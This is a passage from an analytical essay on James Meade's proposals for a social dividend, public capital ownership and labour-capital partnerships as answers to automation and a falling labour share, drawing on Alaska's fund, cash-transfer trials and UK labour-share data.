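The quickest method would be a single large levy on private wealth. Meade rejected it in 1964 because people would stop saving unless they believed it would never happen again. They would believe this only if the levy were so big that the state didn't need another, and a levy that big would cause severe administrative, political and financial difficulties. In the 1940s he had also worried that a levy large enough to save much interest on the debt would have to fall on small and medium fortunes as well as the very largest.

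Meade preferred that the government run budget surpluses every year, helped by the annual wealth tax from his six-point programme. Such a tax takes the same amount from a cautious investor as from an adventurous one with equal wealth, so it discourages risk-taking less than a tax on investment income does. It also discourages rich people from saving, but Meade did not mind this as long as the government saved the revenue. If taxpayers pay a £100 tax bill by saving £70 less and spending £30 less, and the government saves the whole £100, total saving rises by £30. Easier credit or small cuts in other taxes could make up for the lost spending and prevent unemployment.

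Under the same assumptions about capital and growth, a state that starts without debt, saves 5 per cent of national income every year and reinvests all the returns would own half the capital after about 30 years. Starting from Britain's position in 1964, it would take about 50 years. During that time people would pay the extra tax but receive no dividend from the public capital, so one generation would bear much of the cost of a benefit that goes mainly to the next. A government could pay a small dividend from the early returns, but the public capital would then grow more slowly.

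Another method looks faster and needs no surplus. In 1985 a working group of the Social Democratic Party, a centrist party that Meade advised, proposed that companies give new shares to a public fund every year. As openDemocracy describes it, a company might issue 1.5 new shares for every 100 existing ones. If the fund never sold any, it would own 10 per cent of each company after about seven years and half after about 47. The existing shareholders would pay, since each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. If the return were 5 per cent a year, giving away 1.5 per cent of the company each year would cost them almost as much as a 30 per cent tax on that return.

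Alaska avoided most of this difficulty by saving oil revenue. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Karl Widerquist, whom White quotes, argues that other places could do something similar whenever they let private firms use a common resource, such as by mining or polluting the air. No existing owner loses property in that case, though the government gives up money it could have spent on something else. Few countries have enough resources to fund a full social dividend this way.

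### Would people work less?

Meade expected both the payment and the tax behind it to have some effect. Most of the evidence concerns only the payment.

Alaska's dividend is the longest-running example. It paid each eligible resident, including children, $1,000 in 2025 and between $1,000 and $2,000 in many earlier years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no fall in overall employment, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that residents' spending at local businesses created jobs for others.

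Larger payments seem to have a clearer effect on work. In a trial in Texas and Illinois, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. In successive versions of the analysis, the estimated fall in the proportion working or looking for work ranged from two to four percentage points, and the estimated fall in recipients' other income ranged from $1,500 to $2,000 a year. Each extra dollar thus reduced a recipient's other income by between 13 and 18 cents.

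A smaller trial in Stockton, California, gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. In the first year, the proportion with full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 per cent among recipients and from 32 to 37 per cent among people who did not receive the money. With so few people, the difference might be due to chance, and it is much weaker evidence than the results from Texas and Illinois.

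The larger trial makes it unlikely that a moderate payment would lead large numbers of people to give up work, but it suggests a real drawback in lost working hours. Some of that loss may be desirable, since Meade wanted people to be able to refuse a bad job or live modestly as painters and actors. A permanent dividend might reduce work more than a payment that people know will end after three years.

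None of these payments raised the recipients' taxes, because the money came from oil or from outside funders, so the results don't show how people would respond to a basic rate of 80 per cent. They are a better guide to a dividend from a national asset that the state has already built up. Alaska is the closest case because everyone in the local economy receives the money, but the sums there are far too small to live on.

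### Politics, capital flight and private property

A fund that owned half of every large company could give politicians a great deal of power over business. When the Social Democratic Party adopted the idea of a citizens' trust in 1986, its own leaders opposed it as "statist". Meade replied that intermediaries, such as investment trusts, should stand between the government and the firms. This would make political interference harder, but someone would have to decide how to vote the public's shares, and if the shares went unvoted, managers would escape much of the supervision that owners are supposed to provide. Spreading the shares among several independent trusts that compete for good returns would help, though a future parliament could change their instructions.

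Politicians can also cut the dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, faced a budget deficit after oil prices fell and reduced the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, even though the fund was financially sound. Public ownership therefore does not give citizens a secure claim on the income, but a tax-financed dividend is at least as exposed to such cuts.

Wealth taxes and compulsory share issues may also drive capital abroad. Meade had a similar fear in 1964, that heavy taxes on large fortunes would drive away enterprising people. In 1991 he suggested that the European Community could raise its own tax to pay a modest basic income to all citizens of its member countries, which national governments could top up. Every member country would then have some redistribution, whatever its neighbours did, though wealth could still leave Europe. The risk of capital flight is greatest while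 the state is acquiring its shares, because a fund that already owns them can pay the dividend from their returns and can invest in other countries.

Meade favoured only partial public ownership because private property gives people security and independence. A social dividend provides only some of this, because a citizen cannot sell next year's dividend to pay for an emergency today. But Meade also used an absurd example to show that more private wealth is not always better. In it, the state gives every citizen £1 million of government debt and taxes them to pay the interest. Everyone becomes a millionaire with the same net income as before, but the tax rate is about 99.9 per cent and nobody bothers to work.

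## Do the proposals answer a fall in labour's share?

When Meade returned to automation in the 1980s, he was more worried that fear of inflation was preventing a cure for unemployment. Britain had mass unemployment and had only recently brought down very high inflation. Partnerships and the social dividend were partly a response to that situation, so they may not deal as well with a fall in labour's share.

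### What Meade was responding to

Meade (1983), in *A New Keynesian Approach to Full Employment*, a lecture for the centenary of Keynes's birth, asked why governments no longer spent their way out of a slump. He blamed the wage spiral. If output per head rises by 2 per cent a year but everyone wants a real pay rise of 5 per cent, pay goes up by 5 per cent in the first year and costs by 3. Prices then rise by 3 per cent too, so workers ask for 8 per cent, costs rise by 6, and the next claim is for 11.

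Meade wanted governments to keep the nation's total money income growing at a steady, moderate rate, and he wanted pay tribunals to favour wages that would create jobs. Wages could then no longer be a main way of making incomes fairer, so taxes, benefits and the ownership of property would have to do more. This argument does not depend on robots, and Meade thought new technology could explain only a very small part of the roughly 15 per cent fall in British industrial production between 1979 and 1981.

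Meade treated technology as a separate and more distant concern, which he called "Chips and Robots". If chips and robots doubled output without making labour less valuable relative to machines, wages would double along with profits, and people would probably use much of the gain to work shorter hours. In the extreme case, robots would make everything, including other robots, and hardly anyone would be needed to look after them. That would bring back the choice he had described in 1964 between very low wages and unemployment.

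Meade called such effects possible, "though by no means certain", and expected the reality to be much less stark. If technology did shift income heavily towards property, he proposed wider private ownership and what he already called topsy-turvy nationalisation. The profits of robot companies would help pay for a social dividend.

In *Full Employment, New Technologies and the Distribution of Income* (1984), Meade again put wage-setting first. He warned that two developments he welcomed, new technology and workers' participation in running firms, might worsen the problem. The warning about participation anticipates his rule for newcomers, since workers with a say in hiring may keep others out. The Citizen's Income Trust reads the article as recognising that technology had already left only two possibilities, higher pay with fewer jobs or lower pay with more inequality. Meade is more cautious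 in his own summary, where he says only that technology may make matters worse.

Meade does not seem to have been responding to a measured fall in labour's share. In the 1983 lecture he said that profit margins had been "very markedly eroded" during the inflation of the 1970s and 1980s, which is closer to the opposite. Official figures support this for the earlier part of that period. A written answer in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, puts company profits at 14.4 per cent of national income in 1955 and only 1.5 per cent in 1975, after allowing for depreciation and the rising value of stocks. Income from employment rose from 73.3 to 83.5 per cent.

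Labour's share did fall after 1975, but how far depends on the measure:

| Year | ONS measure (per cent) | Bank of England measure, excluding rents (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 70 | 72 |
| 1973 | 65 | 70 |
| 1975 | 71 | 79 |
| 1983 | 59 | 70 |
| 1989 | 55 | 69 |
| 1996 | 54 | 68 |
| Latest in each series | 59.5 (2023) | 75 (2016) |

The 1996 and 2023 figures in the first column come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2024). The earlier figures are approximate, worked out backwards from the yearly percentage changes in DBnomics' *Labour share of income*. The second column comes from FRED's *Labor Share, Whole Economy Excluding Rents*.

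Between 1959 and 1989 labour's share fell by 15 percentage points on the first measure and by 3 on the second. Rent probably explains a good part of the gap between them. The ONS measure counts rent as income from capital, including the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves. Higher rents have little to do with automation. On both measures, some of the fall after 1975 reversed the earlier squeeze on profits.

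The ONS describes a long decline from 1948 to 1996, fastest in the 1980s, so labour's share was falling while Meade worked on *Agathotopia*. But he had proposed the dividend in 1935 and explained the danger of automation in 1964, when the share was high. These percentages cannot be compared with his *q* of 85 per cent, which was a share of personal incomes and so left out the profits companies kept.

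Since 1996 labour's share has risen in Britain and fallen in the United States. GDN Online reports that the American share was 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes a marked loss of workers' bargaining power since the pandemic. The size of the British recovery is disputed. *On Measuring the Labour Income Share*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, treats self-employment income more carefully and finds the recovery modest. The ONS attributes the recovery to the minimum wage, strong employment, more graduates, higher employer pension contributions and a shift towards services.

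Labour's share has thus moved in opposite directions in two countries with access to much the same technology, which suggests that technology alone does not determine it. If powerful employers have held wages below the efficient level, stronger unions or a higher minimum wage can raise labour's share without reducing employment. Meade accepted in 1983 that workers needed unions for this reason. His proposals about capital matter most when the efficient wage itself falls, because raising wages would then reduce employment.

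### The 1993 book

Meade brought the older argument and the newer proposals together in *Liberty, Equality and Efficiency* (1993). Van Trier quotes Meade's definitions of the three aims. Liberty means that people are free to choose their jobs and what they buy, equality means avoiding an intolerable contrast between poverty and great riches, and efficiency means using resources to produce the highest average standard of living that is technically possible.

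Meade's aims of liberty, equality and efficiency often conflict. For example, paying a benefit only to people who are looking for work protects the incentive to work but reduces liberty. In Agathotopia, lower pay for newcomers promotes efficiency, and the unconditional dividend promotes liberty and equality.

The book contains a reworked version of *Agathotopia*, which grew out of a paper Meade gave to a conference of Italian cooperatives in 1988. It also reprints the 1964 lectures, so it describes both the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and the institutions that might prevent it. Meade did not update the 1959 income figures in the lectures, as he probably would have if his case had rested on a recent fall in labour's share.

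He also complained that his colleagues were too busy seeking the best trade-off between inflation and unemployment under existing institutions, and he asked some of them to work on better institutions instead. If they did not accept Agathotopia as the best model, he wrote, "I challenge them to produce a better one".

### Partnerships when the efficient wage falls

Take the partnership with an income of £1,000,000, 600,000 capital shares and 20 workers with 20,000 labour shares each. Suppose new machines raise its income to £1,500,000 after all their costs, while automation elsewhere cuts what a newcomer could earn in another job from £17,000 to £12,000. The dividend per share rises from £1 to £1.50, so each existing worker's income rises from £20,000 to £30,000. Workers on ordinary wages would have no such claim on the gain and might have to accept a pay cut. Partners would keep their labour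 shares even if the machines made them redundant.

Recruits would do much worse. At a dividend of £1.50, a recruit would need only 8,000 labour shares to receive £12,000. If the firm eventually cancelled the labour shares of all 20 original partners and replaced them with people on £12,000, its workers would receive a total of £240,000, and their part of its income would fall from 40 to 16 per cent. If the machines left work for only five of these recruits, the workers' part would be 4 per cent.

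A partnership therefore delays the effect of a lower efficient wage by up to a working lifetime, but does not prevent it. The delay could still be useful, since the state might need 30 to 50 years to acquire half the country's capital. Recruits could build up their own capital shares when the firm retained profit, but they would receive fewer because they held fewer labour shares.

### Public capital when property's share rises

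A public fund becomes more valuable as labour's share falls. If the state owns half of all capital and pays the whole return to citizens in equal amounts, the dividend is 7.5 per cent of average income when labour's share, *q*, is 85 per cent, and 12.5 per cent when it is 75 per cent.

The next table extends Meade's 1959 example, in which the richest 5 per cent received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of earnings. He did not make this calculation himself. It shows the share of total income that the richest 5 per cent would receive, including their own dividend:

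| Labour's share (*q*) | No public fund | State owns half of capital | State owns 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 24.4 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| 75 per cent | 29.3 | 21.6 | 17.1 |
| 50 per cent | 41.5 | 26.3 | 17.1 |

With half of capital in public hands, a fall in *q* from 85 to 75 per cent raises the richest group's share by 1.9 points instead of 4.9. It still rises because the group receives 66 per cent of the private half of property income and 5 per cent of the public half, or 35.5 per cent altogether, which is more than its 17 per cent of earnings. If *s* is the part of capital that the state owns, the two percentages are equal when

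66(1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 17

The solution is *s* = 49/61, or about 80 per cent. Beyond that point, a fall in labour's share would slightly reduce the richest group's share of income.

The calculation assumes that the distributions of earnings and the remaining private property stay the same, and that the fund earns the average return and pays it all out. It leaves out taxes and any effect on work or saving. If the state built its fund by taxing large fortunes, private property would probably become more equally distributed, and the results would be better than the table shows. The results would be worse if automation also concentrated earnings among a few highly paid specialists.

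People without property also benefit to different degrees. Someone with average earnings and no capital receives 92.5 per cent of average income at the higher *q* and 87.5 per cent at the lower one, because the fund makes up half of the ten-point fall in earnings. Someone with half the average earnings and no capital receives 50 per cent at either *q*. When the state owns half of capital, a fall in *q* lowers the relative income of propertyless people who earn more than half the average and raises that of those who earn less. If automation makes the country much richer, all of them could still be better off in absolute terms.

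The choice of one half has some basis in Meade's own work. Kimura's *James Edward Meade on Social Dividend* quotes a passage from the 1993 book in which the Agathotopian state owns 50 per cent of the country's capital and uses the income to fund part of the social dividend. The passage supports the figure that Stuart White gave without a reference, although it describes an imaginary country and does not set a target for Britain.

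Kimura also reports that the book's diagrams set the guaranteed minimum at a third of average income. A dividend at that level would cost a third of national income. The income from half of the capital would pay for only part of that, less than a quarter if labour's share, *q*, were 85 per cent and three-eighths if it were 75 per cent. It would cover the whole cost only if *q* fell to about 33 per cent.

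Public capital also does more to reduce taxes as labour's share falls. In the earlier budget example, public spending was 55 per cent of national income and the state owned half the capital. The tax rate was 48.6 per cent when capital's share of income was 25 per cent, and it would fall to 40 per cent if that share doubled. Without public capital, the rate would be 55 per cent in both cases.

How much of this gain lasts depends on why capital's share has risen. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the state reinvests enough to keep its half of the capital. If capital is still worth five years' national income but earns 10 per cent instead of 5, the tax rate is 46.7 per cent. If the return is still 5 per cent but there is twice as much capital, the state has to reinvest twice as much, and the rate is 53.3 per cent. Public ownership therefore reduces taxes much more when capital's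 share rises because the return is higher than when it rises because there is more capital.

The state would also need to own the right assets before their value rose. A government that bought shares after investors had recognised the value of automation would pay a price that already included the expected profits. A fund that held only company shares would gain nothing from higher housing rents, which probably contributed to the fall in the ONS measure. Meade's 1935 plan, under which the state might also have bought land, would have dealt with that better.

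### Did Meade neglect technological change?

Meade's last book, *Full Employment Regained?* (1995), presents the dividend, now called a citizen's income, as a reliable income that does not come from work. People's living standards would then depend less on pay, and employers could set pay with more regard to employment. The Citizen's Income Trust regrets that the book took too little account of how technology was changing the labour market. The Trust suggests that full employment in the traditional sense may be neither possible nor desirable, and that Meade was still thinking of large companies while technology was producing more varied kinds of business.

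The first criticism is only partly fair. In the 1983 lecture, Meade hoped that income from property would turn involuntary unemployment into voluntary leisure. Full employment in this sense means people who want a job at the going wage can find one, and it is compatible with a very short working week. It does not guarantee that the wage will be enough to live on, so the dividend is necessary.

The Trust's point about firms is stronger. A self-employed courier or designer may have no partnership to join, and someone who moves between short contracts would keep losing labour shares. Both would receive the dividend, so changes of this kind make the dividend more important relative to partnerships. Kimura, who also considers automation and AI, suggests re-examining the dividend as a way to reform how people work, but does not estimate what it would do if labour's share fell.

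### Public fund or private holdings

The labour economist Richard Freeman argued in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015) that workers who own part of the capital can benefit from machines that replace them. He favoured employee share ownership and profit-sharing. This approach is close to the purpose of Meade's capital shares, and it gives people property that they control. But it mainly helps people who have jobs, especially in the most profitable firms, and does little for someone whom automation has kept out of work from the start.

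Spreading private property more widely can achieve almost as much as a public fund. If the richest 5 per cent received 40 per cent of property income instead of 66, their share of total income would rise from 20.5 to 22.8 per cent as labour's share, *q*, fell from 85 to 75 per cent, without any fund. That is only slightly worse than if the state owned half of all capital and private property were not spread more widely. With both measures, the richest 5 per cent's share would rise from 17.8 to 18.4 per cent. To stop the rise altogether, the state would need to own about 66 per cent of capital if private property were more widely spread, compared with 80 per cent if it were not.

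O'Neill (2015) notes in *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution* that the philosopher John Rawls treated a property-owning democracy and liberal socialism as alternatives, whereas Meade wanted elements of both as well as the welfare state. The calculation supports Meade, since using one measure reduces how much of the other is needed. A mixture also spreads the political risk, because private holdings may become concentrated again as some owners sell or save more than others, and a public fund depends on politicians leaving it alone.

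### Ownership or taxation

O'Neill compares Meade with the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* used historical data to show how wealth becomes concentrated. Both men worried that capital's share would rise and that large fortunes would earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty became best known for proposing a progressive global tax on wealth. Meade wanted to change who owned the capital, which O'Neill considers a deeper remedy because redistribution deals only with the symptoms. Piketty later conceded that he might have paid too much attention to taxing capital and too little to other forms of property.

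O'Neill makes Meade sound more certain than he was. He writes that Meade predicted a relentless rise in the productivity of capital relative to labour, but Meade called the outcome "possible, though not certain" in 1964 and used similar words in 1983.

Ownership and taxation can also have similar effects. A 50 per cent tax on all property income, with the revenue shared equally among citizens, would leave the richest 5 per cent with the same 19.8 and 21.6 per cent as a fund that owned half of capital. The tax revenue would also grow automatically as labour's share fell, and the tax could begin next year.

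The case for a public fund over a tax therefore rests mainly on incentives. Once the state owns half the capital, private savers can keep the full return on their own investments, whereas the tax would take half the return on every new investment. The state would still need taxes or compulsory share issues to acquire its capital, so the fund's advantage would come late. If labour's share fell quickly, a government would probably have to rely on taxation at first, while it built up the fund.

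### National or international action

A global wealth tax would require governments to share information and cooperate on an unprecedented scale. O'Neill notes that Piketty offered it mainly as a standard for judging other proposals. Meade's idea of a modest payment across the European Community was less ambitious but also depended on agreement among governments.

A country can build up a public fund without such an agreement, and the fund can invest abroad. O'Neill cites Norway's, which in 2015 owned roughly 1 per cent of the world's company shares. Investing abroad could matter a great deal if automation lowered wages in Britain while most of the profits went to American companies. A British tax might not reach those profits, and a fund that held only British shares would largely miss them, but a fund with shares around the world would receive part of them.

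Poor countries have less to invest. Mauritius, where Meade first saw the conflict between efficient wages and fair incomes, could not easily have bought a large stake in foreign industry. A European dividend would have paid Mauritians nothing.
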